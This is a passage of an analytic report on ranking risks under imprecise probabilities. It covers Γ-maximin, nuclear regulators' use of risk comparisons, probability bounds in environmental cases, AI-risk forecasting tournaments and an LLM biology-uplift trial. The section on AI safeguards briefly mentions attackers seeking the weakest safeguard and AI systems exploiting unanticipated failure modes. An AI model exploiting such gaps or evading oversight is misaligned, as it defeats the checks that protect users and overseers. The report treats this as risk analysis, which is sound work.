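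Elga's argument is about the beliefs of one perfectly rational person, and he allows that the same evidence may permit different sharp probabilities. A panel whose members each have a sharp probability can therefore still need a credal set to describe what they agree on. But the panel can make the same mistake as the person with the two bets. Suppose attackers will use one of two routes, and blocking either route costs $10 million and saves $25 million if the attackers choose it. One member puts the probability of the first route at 10% and another puts it at 80%. If each purchase needs unanimous approval, the first member vetoes blocking the first route and the other vetoes blocking the second, although blocking both would certainly gain $5 million.

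The panel could avoid this by voting on the two purchases as a package, because buying both is better than buying neither under every prior. This is a kind of plan, and Elga's objection to plans is weaker for an organisation than for his imaginary gambler. A developer that abandons a plan its board has approved has to explain why, and may lose regulators' trust.

### Seidenfeld's case against Γ-maximin

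In a series of decisions, Γ-maximin, the rule that best survives Elga's argument, can require people to pay to avoid relevant information. Elga notes in the errata that the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld showed this in 2004. It can happen because of dilation, in which an observation widens a range of probabilities whatever the result.

The earlier example had a model with a 10% chance of a serious flaw and an automated scan whose flags might or might not be related to flaws. Suppose releasing the model brings in $15 million and a flaw would cost $100 million. Without the scan, the release is worth $5 million on average. After the scan, the probability of a flaw is anywhere from 0 to 20%, whether or not the scan flags the model. In the worst case, the release then loses $5 million on average, so Γ-maximin favours withholding the model. A developer who foresees this would pay up to $5 million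 to release the model without scanning it. Bewley's rule gives the same result if withholding the model is the status quo. E-admissibility does not force the developer to pay, because after the scan it permits releasing the model as well as withholding it.

Γ-maximin also violates the independence axiom of standard decision theory, which requires that a preference between two options stay the same when someone mixes both with a third. Gilboa and colleagues defend the violation. Suppose one bet pays 1 if an event happens, another pays 1 if it does not, and nobody knows anything about the event's probability. A person might be indifferent between the two bets but prefer an equal mixture of them to either one, because the mixture is worth one half whatever happens. This seems a sensible reason to prefer the mixture, but it does not make paying to avoid a safety test more attractive.

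Despite these objections, Γ-maximin can work well when data determine how wide the credal set is. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine-learning system that applies Γ-maximin to the most severe losses and uses a wider credal set where there are few similar training examples. In experiments, the system reliably avoided catastrophic decisions and lost little average performance. Assessors of catastrophic AI risk have no comparable data to set the width, so how pessimistic Γ-maximin is depends on where they decide to stop adding priors. In the safeguard example, raising the highest admissible probability from one in a thousand to one in a hundred would raise the price that Γ-maximin supports from $50 million to $500 million a year.

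## How regulators have used rankings and bounded probabilities

Regulators have sometimes kept using a study's comparisons after losing confidence in its estimate of the total risk. The clearest case is from US nuclear power. In 1979, officials rejected a published figure for the overall risk of a reactor accident but let staff use the same study to compare designs. Bounded probabilities accompanied decisions about a polluted river, food and an invasive crayfish, but mostly did not change them.

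### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates the chance of a rare accident by combining the chances of the smaller failures that could lead to it. Analysts start with an event such as a burst pipe and draw an event tree, which branches on whether each safety system works or fails. For each system they draw a fault tree, which shows the combinations of component failures that would disable it. If they know how often pipes burst and how often each component fails, they can calculate how often the accident should happen.

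The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the best-known early study of this kind, the *Reactor Safety Study*, in 1975. A team led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT spent three years on the two main types of US reactor. Commercial reactors of those types had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting their fuel. That record alone shows only, with 95% confidence, that the chance of a meltdown is below about 1.5% per reactor per year.

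The team's probabilities were far too low to confirm from experience. The team estimated a person's yearly chance of dying in an accident at any of 100 plants at one in 5 billion, compared with one in 4,000 for a car accident. It also estimated that other accidents and natural disasters were about 10,000 times more likely than plant accidents to kill large numbers of people. It allowed for its probabilities to be wrong by a factor of five in either direction.

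After a senior congressman expressed misgivings about the study, the NRC asked seven experts, chaired by Harold Lewis of the University of California, to review it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low. They were certain that the study's team had understated the uncertainty, but could not say by how much. Some errors made reactors look too dangerous, such as leaving out operators' ability to improvise during an accident. Others probably made them look too safe, such as the weak treatment of common-cause failures, in which one event disables several components meant to back each other up.

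Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* examined the review alongside earlier ones by the electricity industry's research institute. It reached a firmer conclusion, that the 1975 estimate was most likely 12 times too high and its error range 13 times too narrow.

Corrections of that size would not reverse a 10,000-fold difference. Even if the probabilities were wrong by a factor of 65, thirteen times what the team allowed for, reactors would still be much less likely to kill large numbers of people. But the comparison counted only deaths soon after an accident and left out later cancers, which the team calculated separately. Lewis and colleagues also doubted that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human mistakes contributed as little to the risk as the team had concluded. Varying the probabilities of the accidents already in the model would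 not have exposed either problem.

The reviewers had a higher opinion of the study's comparisons between types of accident. Rasmussen's team had found that small coolant leaks, human errors and transients (operating disturbances) were important contributors to the risk. Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research and regulatory priorities still did not reflect this finding.

### What the NRC kept in 1979

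In January 1979 the NRC's chairman sent Congress the Commission's response (Hendrie, 1979). The Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable, but it still supported wider use of the method. Chilk (1979), in *Staff Actions Regarding Risk Assessment Review Group Report*, told the staff how they could use risk assessments in the meantime.

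| Use | Condition |
|---|---|
| Comparing nuclear power with other risks | State the wide uncertainty in the study's results |
| Estimating how often a subsystem fails | Have adequate data, and either quantify the uncertainty or support a cautious analysis |
| Ranking accident sequences or plant features | They must be similar enough that gaps in the data do not invalidate the comparison |
| Comparing alternative designs or requirements | Take the reviewers' criticisms into account |

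The third row's condition that the accidents or features be similar serves the same purpose as the shared probability of an attempt in the earlier attack example. Two designs for one cooling system have to withstand the same burst pipes, so an error in the estimated frequency of burst pipes affects both. A reactor and a dam have far less in common, so the staff had to be more careful when comparing them.

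The staff could use these rankings in a decision, but they could not use the study's probabilities as the main basis for one. Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The accident began with a transient and continued with a small loss of coolant through a stuck valve, and operator errors made it worse. All three were on the list of important contributors that the reviewers had accused the NRC of neglecting. One accident cannot prove a ranking right, but the NRC could have acted on this ranking without first settling whether the estimate of total risk was too high or too low.

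Even very similar plants can be hard to compare. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the NRC, describes Watts Bar and Sequoyah, two Tennessee plants with the same Westinghouse design and owner. Analysts originally calculated that an accident was about 13 times more likely at Watts Bar than at Sequoyah, but later recalculations reduced the ratio to two. Watts Bar still had the higher estimate, but most of the original difference seems to have come from the calculations rather than the plants. Comparing two options cancels their shared errors only if analysts treat both the same way.

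### Regulating the change in risk

The NRC later built comparisons into its rules for modifying a plant. The main measure is core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents that seriously damage the fuel, per reactor per year. Suppose an owner wants to test a valve less often. Under the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), usually called Regulatory Guide 1.174, the owner estimates how much this would change the core damage frequency. The size of the change determines what the owner has to show about the total core damage frequency.

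| Change in core damage frequency | What the owner has to show about the total |
|---|---|
| Clear decrease | Nothing |
| Increase of less than one in a million | Normally nothing, unless there are signs that the total is well above one in 10,000 |
| Increase of between one in a million and one in 100,000 | The total is below one in 10,000 |
| Increase of more than one in 100,000 | The NRC would not normally consider the change |

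A second set of limits, ten times lower, covers accidents that release a lot of radioactivity early on.

For a decrease, the NRC needs only the direction of the change. It accepts that an owner can usually establish this from an understanding of the plant, without a detailed calculation. For an increase, the owner also has to put an upper limit on its size, which a ranking cannot provide. If the size were as uncertain as in the attack example, the owner could still show that a change was a decrease, but might be unable to tell which of the other three rows applied to an increase.

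A change in risk is often easier to estimate than the total risk, because only the uncertainties in the affected part of the risk model matter. The NRC lets owners design a modification to avoid the gaps in their risk models. For example, an owner with no good model of accidents during shutdown could propose a change that affects the plant only at full power. Changing one of the options in this way makes the comparison robust, and can be much easier than reducing the uncertainty.

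Owners must also show that reasonable alternative assumptions would not significantly change the result. An alternative is reasonable if the technical community broadly accepts it and its technical basis is at least as sound as that of the assumption in use. This standard admits only a narrow range of priors, because it excludes views that most engineers reject but cannot rule out. The main calculation uses average values, so an owner can satisfy the NRC without running the difference test over a wide credal set.

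A rule about changes must also account for small increases that add up. Twenty modifications that each added 0.9 in a million would all fall in the second row of the table, but a single modification that added the same total, 18 in a million, would fall in the last row. The NRC therefore tracks cumulative changes. It also considers backup protections, safety margins and monitoring plans, so it never decides a case on the calculated change alone.

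### Ranking components by importance

A nuclear plant has far too many components for its owner to give them all the same attention. Engineers rank them with importance measures, three of which are in common use:

- **Fussell-Vesely importance** is the share of the total risk that comes from accidents involving the component's failure.
- **Risk achievement worth** is the factor by which the risk would rise if the component were certain to fail.
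- **Risk reduction worth** is the factor by which the risk would fall if the component never failed.

Suppose a cooling system fails if its only valve fails or if both its pumps fail. The valve fails on 0.1% of demands, and each pump fails independently on 2%. Both pumps fail on 0.04% of demands, so the system fails on about 0.14%.

| Component | Fussell-Vesely importance | Risk achievement worth | Risk reduction worth |
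|---|---|---|---|
| Valve | 71% | 714 | 3.5 |
| Each pump | 29% | 15 | 1.4 |

The valve ranks first on all three measures. An engineer can calculate them without knowing how often the plant needs emergency cooling, because that frequency multiplies every term and cancels out.

The frequency of an emergency does not cancel out when the components being compared matter in different kinds of emergency. Suppose a component contributes 0.1 in a million to a core damage frequency of 10 in a million, so its Fussell-Vesely importance is 1%. Analysts then add a deliberately pessimistic estimate of 40 in a million for fires, in which the component plays no part. Its importance falls to 0.2%, although the component has not changed. An industry guide suggested a cut-off of 0.5% for components, so the pessimistic fire estimate would reclassify this one as unimportant.

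The NRC also objects to using the same cut-off at every plant. Where the core damage frequency is one in 100,000 per year, a component with an importance of 0.5% accounts for one accident in 20 million years. At a plant with ten times the risk, a component with the same importance accounts for one in 2 million years. An owner who wants to relax requirements for low-ranked components therefore has to relate the cut-off to the limits on changes in total risk.

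Rankings of single components can also miss the importance of a group, since each member may look unimportant only because the others back it up. The NRC asks owners to consider the combined effect and to check whether the ranking depends on uncertain failure rates, common-cause failures or assumptions about what operators would do. It generally treats a component as highly significant unless the owner who wants to relax the requirements provides compelling evidence that it is not.

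A nuclear plant owner can use a component's low importance ranking to justify testing it less often. The Union of Concerned Scientists complains that the NRC approves such reductions based on incomplete and inaccurate risk assessments. It cites a backup shutdown system in General Electric reactors that was rated highly reliable but was much less reliable in practice. If analysts underestimate how often a component fails, they will also underestimate its Fussell-Vesely importance.

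### Testing whether a component ranking is robust

An ordinary importance ranking uses one failure probability per component. Toppila and Salo (2012), in *Prioritizing Failure Events in Fault Tree Analysis Using Interval-valued Probability Estimates*, replaced each probability with an interval. In their method, one component dominates another if it is at least as important for every combination of values in the intervals and more important for some. This rule is close to the difference test, but it compares importance instead of expected harm.

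Their example is a system with seven components. It fails only if all three of these conditions hold:

- component 1 or component 2 fails
- component 3 or component 4 fails
- component 7 fails, or components 5 and 6 both fail

If every component has a 2% chance of failing, the Fussell-Vesely importance is 98% for component 7, 50% for components 1 to 4, and 2% for components 5 and 6. With p₁ as the failure probability of component 1, and so on, component 1 is more important than component 5 whenever

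p₁ × p₇ > p₂ × p₅ × p₆

If every probability is between 1% and 3%, the left-hand side is at least 0.0001 and the right-hand side is at most 0.000027, so the ranking is robust.

If the lower limit stays at 1%, the inequality holds for every combination until the upper limit reaches about 4.6%, the cube root of 0.0001. Toppila and Salo report that no component dominates another once the upper limit is 4%, but this does not follow from their formula. Component 7 also stays above components 5 and 6 until the upper limit reaches 10%.

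The ranking would be far more robust if all seven components were identical and shared a single unknown failure probability p. The condition would then be p² > p³, which is true for every p between 0 and 1. The method cannot use this because it lets each probability vary separately. In *Tools for analyzing epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic risk analysis* (2013), Laitonen, Losoi and colleagues, who programmed the method for Finland's Technical Research Centre, suggest extending it to cover links between probabilities. They note that if one pump's failure rate is near the top of its interval, an identical pump's probably is too. In its ordinary uncertainty analyses, the NRC already expects components governed by the same parameter to share the same sampled value.

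Toppila and Salo also tested their method on a reactor's residual heat removal system, which cools the fuel after shutdown. The model had 31 failure events, and the intervals were 90% confidence intervals from ordinary fault tree data. Few events dominated others. On the usual estimates, the fifth-ranked event had an importance of 5.9% and the twelfth had 0.5%, but neither dominated the other. Some such pairs might become comparable if the analysis accounted for links between the inputs.

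Computing time is not a serious obstacle. Toppila and Salo (2013) solved the same model in seconds in *A Computational Framework for Prioritization of Events in Fault Tree Analysis*. In *Selection of risk reduction portfolios under interval-valued probabilities* (2017), they moved from ranking single events to choosing a package of improvements within a budget. This research did not decide a regulatory case, but it gives owners a practical way to check a ranking before using it to cut back on tests.

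### Probability bounds for a river and for food

Environmental agencies usually study uncertainty with Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The analyst has to choose a distribution for each input and decide how the inputs are related. Probability bounds analysis avoids some of these choices by calculating the lowest and highest probabilities compatible with what the analyst knows.

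Suppose that 10% of the anglers on a polluted river eat unusually large amounts of fish, and that 10% fish on its most polluted stretch. A simulation that treats the two habits as independent would find that 1% of anglers have both. If nobody knows whether the habits are related, the true share could be anything from 0 to 10%. If a regulator can tolerate a share of up to 5%, the simulation suggests there is no problem, but the bounds leave the question open. If it can tolerate 15%, both methods indicate that the share is acceptable.

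The US Environmental Protection Agency presented probability bounds alongside Monte Carlo results in its assessment of the Housatonic River. A General Electric plant in Pittsfield, Massachusetts, had released PCBs, toxic industrial chemicals that build up in fish. People's exposure depended on habits the agency was uncertain about, such as how much local fish they ate. The bounds do not appear to have changed the decision to clean up the river, because conventional estimates for heavily exposed people already pointed to a serious risk from eating the fish.

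The European Food Safety Authority's 2018 guidance on uncertainty lets experts give a range of probabilities when they cannot justify a single number. For example, they can judge a conclusion to be 66% to 90% likely, or more than 90% likely.

In a 2022 opinion on dietary sugars, the Authority's experts graded the evidence that various sugars cause various diseases, with "moderate" certainty meaning a probability of 50% to 75% and "high" certainty meaning more than 75%. These grades rank the possible links by strength of evidence, but not by how much disease each causes. The experts had hoped to set a safe upper limit on sugar intake but could not, because the risk rose steadily across the range of intakes studied. More certainty that sugar causes a disease would not have given them a limit. They advised keeping added and free sugars as low as possible in an adequate diet.

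### Six options for an invasive crayfish

In November 2012, marmorkrebs turned up in Sweden. This invasive crayfish reproduces by cloning and threatens native species through disease and competition. People immediately removed twelve, but by the following spring nobody knew whether others had survived a very cold winter. *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* (Sahlin, Troffaes and Edsman, 2021) analysed the six options managers had considered.

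| Option | Chance of eradicating any crayfish present | Result of the first analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing except inform the public | 0 | Kept |
| Remove crayfish by fishing | 5% to 25% | Kept |
| Drain the water and remove them by hand | 30% to 50% | Kept |
| Drain, dredge and sieve | 40% to 70% | Kept |
| Drain and use a degradable biocide | 100% | Ruled out |
| Drain, raise the pH and remove them by hand | 70% to 80% | Ruled out |

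Sahlin and colleagues let the prior probability that crayfish were still present range from 10% to 90%, and put the chance that trial fishing would detect any if they were there at 10% to 50%. The fishing found none. By Bayes' rule, the probability that crayfish were present was then between about 5% and 89%, so the evidence had hardly narrowed the range.

The managers also had to weigh eradication against other goals. An expert scored each option from 1 to 4 on its ecological impact, how long that impact would last, its feasibility and its cost, and gave ranges for how much each criterion mattered. Sahlin and colleagues applied interval dominance, which ruled out the biocide even though the experts expected it always to work. With the expert's weights, the biocide scored at most about 1.7, mainly because it was difficult to use, while doing nothing scored at least about 2.2.

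The first analysis left four options with overlapping ranges. Sahlin and colleagues then repeated it at each extreme combination of the prior and the detection probability. They report that this ruled out one of the four, dredging and sieving, and left doing nothing, fishing, and draining with removal by hand.

The difference test produces another ranking from the same inputs. Doing nothing and fishing have identical scores on all four criteria, and if crayfish remain, the two ecological scores drop from 4 to 1 under both options. Let P be the probability that crayfish are present, β the chance that fishing eradicates them, and w the combined weight of the two ecological criteria. Then

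advantage of fishing over doing nothing = 3 × P × β × w

All three quantities are positive throughout their ranges, so fishing is better under every admissible combination, by about 0.005 to 0.45 points. Interval dominance does not show this because it lets P and w differ between the two options. Sahlin and colleagues chose interval dominance because the options affect whether the crayfish survive, but only β depends on the option.

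Sahlin and colleagues also conclude that fishing would have been better than doing nothing. But this ranking depends on fishing being exactly as cheap and easy as doing nothing. If the expert had scored the feasibility of fishing at 3.9 instead of 4, a difference too small for the four-point scale to show, doing nothing would have been better under some admissible priors.

The managers had chosen to do nothing in 2013, years before the analysis came out, so the bounds did not influence their decision. Nobody has observed marmorkrebs in Sweden since. This does not show that doing nothing was the best choice, because the winter may already have killed any that remained.

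### Adapting probabilistic risk assessment for AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of the nuclear method for general-purpose AI systems. Assessors search systematically for hazards, starting from a system's capabilities, its knowledge and what it can do in the world. They trace how these could lead to harm in society, and document their evidence and assumptions at each step. Because there is little or no historical data on the worst harms, they place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of giving precise values. Wisakanto and colleagues compare this to probability bounds analysis. A workbook then combines the results into a report card of estimated risk levels.

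Broad bands reflect the uncertainty, but they can hide a robust ranking. The two models in the attack example would often fall in the same tenfold band, and readers of the report card could think their risks are equal. Bands can also exaggerate a difference. Risks of 0.9 and 1.1 in 10,000 are nearly the same but fall on opposite sides of a boundary. Assessors could avoid both problems by estimating the difference or ratio between two models directly, as the NRC does when an owner modifies a plant.

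The NRC's requirement that options be similar should work well for comparing a model with and without a particular filter, or two versions of a model released to the same users. Its leniency towards small increases in risk would be harder to copy. A reactor owner can skip calculating total risk only if nothing suggests that it is well above one in 10,000 a year, and AI assessors have no comparable agreement about total risk. AI assessors would also need to track cumulative changes, as the NRC does.

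Component rankings are the hardest to transfer to AI. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that engineers cannot break a modern AI model down into parts with known failure rates, as they can a power grid. The NRC is still working out how to judge risk assessments for unfamiliar reactors, and in August 2026 it issued a revised trial guide for non-light-water designs. But those reactors have pumps and valves that engineers can test separately. The closest equivalent in AI may be the safeguards around a model, such as filters, monitoring and access limits, because testers can estimate how often each one fails.

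A developer who ranked safeguards this way would have to account for attackers who can look for the weakest one, a problem reactor owners mostly do not face. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that an AI system may also find and exploit ways of failing that its designers did not anticipate. A safeguard might therefore look unimportant only because attackers currently prefer another route, and become important as soon as the developer relaxes it. Before relaxing a safeguard, the developer should let testers attack the system with that safeguard weakened, and compare the results with those for the full system.

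## Whether comparisons hold where AI risk estimates disagree

In published forecasts, groups with very different estimates of AI risk agree on some comparisons but not others. They tend to agree that a new AI capability would raise a given risk, but they often disagree about whether AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The largest trial of novices using AI for laboratory biology could not establish whether the AI helped or hindered them.

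### Ranking hazards in a forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term forecasts, and 80 experts, some of them specialists in AI, nuclear weapons or biology. For most questions, they made individual forecasts, discussed them in teams and then revised them. A "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, and "extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. The forecasts predate ChatGPT and are weak evidence about current risk, but they can still be used to check whether people who disagree about how large the risks are rank hazards similarly.

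The table gives median probabilities by 2100. The AI figures come from Hadshar's write-up of that part of the tournament with the Forecasting Research Institute. The nuclear figures come from the institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, and the biological figures come from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* Each "specialist" figure is from experts on that hazard.

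| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists | Specialists ÷ superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.85 |
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 2 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Extinction from pathogens | 0.012% | 1.01% | 84 |

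The ratio of the specialists' estimates to the superforecasters', shown in the last column, ranges from 0.85 to 84. If it were constant, both groups would rank the hazards the same way, but their rankings differ. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe, while the specialists' estimates were highest for AI. For extinction, both groups' estimates were highest for AI, but they differed on which hazard came second.

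Williams reports that every group in the tournament considered pathogens the least likely of the three hazards to cause extinction. The specialists' own figures seem to conflict with this, since they put pathogens above nuclear weapons. But seven biology specialists answered the final survey on pathogens and 13 nuclear specialists answered the questions on nuclear weapons, and either panel may have been unusually worried about its own subject. Williams adds that the institute recruited some experts through organisations that work on existential risk, so the biology panel was probably more worried than the field as a whole.

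The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons also depends on the period. A ratio above 1 in the next table means that the group's figures are higher for AI than for nuclear weapons.

| Outcome | AI risk ÷ nuclear risk, superforecasters | AI risk ÷ nuclear risk, specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 0.53 | 1.5 |
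| Extinction by 2030 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 3 | 9.2 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 5.1 | 5.5 |

The groups agree on the order in three of the six rows. They disagree about catastrophe by 2050 and by 2100, and the specialists' figures for extinction by 2030 are tied.

In every row, the two groups' ratios of AI risk to nuclear risk are closer together than their estimates of AI risk. For extinction by 2030, the AI estimates differ by a factor of 200 and the ratios by a factor of 10. This narrowing is almost guaranteed because specialists also gave higher figures for nuclear risk, and dividing by the higher figure shrinks the gap. For catastrophes, the groups disagree more about the ratio than about nuclear risk. For example, their ratios for catastrophe by 2100 differ by a factor of 2.8, and their nuclear estimates by a factor of 2.

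The nearly identical ratios in the bottom row may well be a coincidence, though the row looks like the best evidence for steady comparisons because its AI estimates differ almost eightfold. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that experts and superforecasters disagreed about nuclear extinction largely because they disagreed about nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, which has nothing to do with whether AI systems will escape human control. Two separate disagreements happened to be about the same size here, whereas in the attack example one unknown affected both risks equally.

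A ranking of medians can also differ from the ranking that most members of a group hold. Suppose three forecasters put AI risk at 1%, 3% and 4%, and nuclear risk at 2%, 5% and 1%, respectively. The median is 3% for AI and 2% for nuclear weapons, yet two of the three think nuclear weapons are the greater risk. To test a ranking properly, researchers would have to compare each person's two forecasts and count how many people rate each risk higher.

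The participants agreed more about how to divide resources. The institute asked them how they would allocate an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on catastrophic risks. Hadshar reports that both groups gave AI risk the largest share on all three questions, except that superforecasters gave more of the $50 billion to nuclear risk in the final survey. Someone can give the next $10,000 to AI risk because others have neglected it, without thinking it is the greatest danger.

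### One hazard under different conditions

Forecasters agree more readily on how much a condition changes a risk than on how large the risk is. After the tournament, the institute asked how likely human extinction would be by 2100 if artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% for AI-caused extinction to 1%, and the AI specialists' rose from 2% to 6%. The groups' original estimates differed ninefold, but the superforecasters' rose by a factor of 4.4 and the specialists' by a factor of 3. Their agreement on direction isn't very informative, because such AI can cause extinction only if it is built, so assuming its arrival should raise the estimate.

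*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a follow-up study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, brought together 22 people from opposite ends of the debate. The "concerned" group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The "skeptical" group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%, about 167 times lower.

The skeptics would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 208 to reach the concerned group's starting point. The two groups may disagree partly about timing, since 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that even some skeptics see a real chance of a catastrophe within the next thousand years.

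The institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, examined more specific changes. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached several hypothetical capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The generalists' answers were similar. The institute reports in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* that some capabilities respondents had expected around 2030 arrived within months, which made the forecasts conditional on those capabilities more relevant.

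A fivefold rise in the median doesn't mean every expert expected a fivefold rise, or any rise. The same caution applies to the experts' answers to the study's questions about mitigation measures.

### A trial that left the direction uncertain

In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues directly tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work. Their study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants worked without instruction for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether they completed all three core tasks: growing human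 cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with effects ranging from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI more than doubling it. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

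Other measures favoured AI. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks and was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that combined the evidence from all the tasks. For a typical task of this kind, it gave a ratio of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helps.

An 85.5% probability under one model does not make a ranking robust. It corresponds to odds of 5.9 to 1, so an assessor who accepted the rest of the model but started with odds of a benefit 5.9 times lower would end at 50%. The ranking also depends on the choice of analysis, because for the three core tasks together the raw results favour the internet group, while the combined model favours AI by a ratio of 1.32. The combined model can reverse the ranking because it draws on all five tasks instead of nine successes. Hong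 and colleagues chose this model after seeing how few people had succeeded, which is a reason to treat its result as suggestive.

The trial is also out of date. Its participants used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, which often gave them wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Hong and colleagues note that newer specialised systems make fewer such errors, and that later users may be better at getting help from AI. If newer models help beginners at least as much as the older ones did, the lower end of the interval still applies to them but the upper end does not. The figure of 2.62 cannot serve as an upper limit on how much a model released in late 2026 would help.

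In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known.

| | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
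| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The biosecurity experts' medians were between those of the other two groups. All three groups therefore expected AI to help, and all three overestimated how many people would succeed with it. A true success rate of 27% would have produced about 21 successes in the AI group, but there were only four. Every ratio the forecasters predicted is inside the trial's confidence interval, however, so the trial showed that their predicted success rates were too high but did not settle whether their predicted ratios were right.

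Forecasters reacted differently to the result. Before they saw it, the middle half of their estimates of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Some of the nine may have been moving towards the group, since the forecasters had also seen one another's forecasts by then.

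The forecasters agreed more about a stronger hypothetical result. If a trial found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate of outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%, and the median would rise in every group of forecasters. A fivefold effect in the laboratory would only about double the estimated risk, presumably because an outbreak also depends on many things that the trial would not test.

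### Ratios and totals in risk models

Quantitative risk models can make comparisons steadier by separating the effect of AI from the risk that existed before it. The models of AI-assisted cyberattacks that Murray and colleagues built at SaferAI, a French non-profit, multiply four factors: attackers, attempts, the chance of success and damage. The ratio of the risk with AI to the risk without it is then

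r₁ × r₂ × r₃ × r₄

where each r is the factor by which AI multiplies one of the four. The original number of attackers, and every other starting value, cancels out.

Suppose AI raises the number of attackers by 20%, the attempts by 30%, the chance of success by 50% and the damage by 10%. The risk then rises by a factor of about 2.6 (1.2 × 1.3 × 1.5 × 1.1). If each of the four starting values could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the total risk could be wrong by a factor of 10,000, but the ratio would still be 2.6. But if each of the four multipliers could also be wrong by a factor of 1.5, the ratio could be anything from 0.5 to 13. It would still be far less uncertain than the total, but the assessor would no longer know whether AI increases the risk. This may be close to the real situation, since Murray and colleagues treat even the direction of their results as tentative.

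GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates yearly deaths from epidemics started by lone attackers. Its author and 11 reviewers (six subject experts and five superforecasters) each gave a low, a middle and a high figure. Those ranges are for total deaths, so they do not show whether the reviewers agree about the effect of AI.

### Do unreliable probabilities make rankings unreliable?

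The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of existential risk from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they consider three ways to justify such an estimate. One is to extrapolate from similar events, but there are none. Another is to calculate the risk from a theory, as astronomers partly can for asteroid impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The third is to rely on the forecaster's own judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as guesswork. They add that a liberal government should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

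A good track record is almost no evidence of skill with rare events, so it would not make the guesses reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who is identical except that they never give a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show that the first is better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so their short-term record also gives no reason to prefer either group's view of AI.

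Whether the argument also undermines rankings depends on how the errors are distributed. A forecaster who overestimates every risk tenfold still ranks them correctly. One who never gives an estimate below 1% rates a one-in-a-thousand risk and a one-in-a-million risk equally, but does not reverse their order. An error can reverse a ranking if it affects one side of the comparison more than the other, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect errors of this kind. They argue that people who think AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that people worried about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting.

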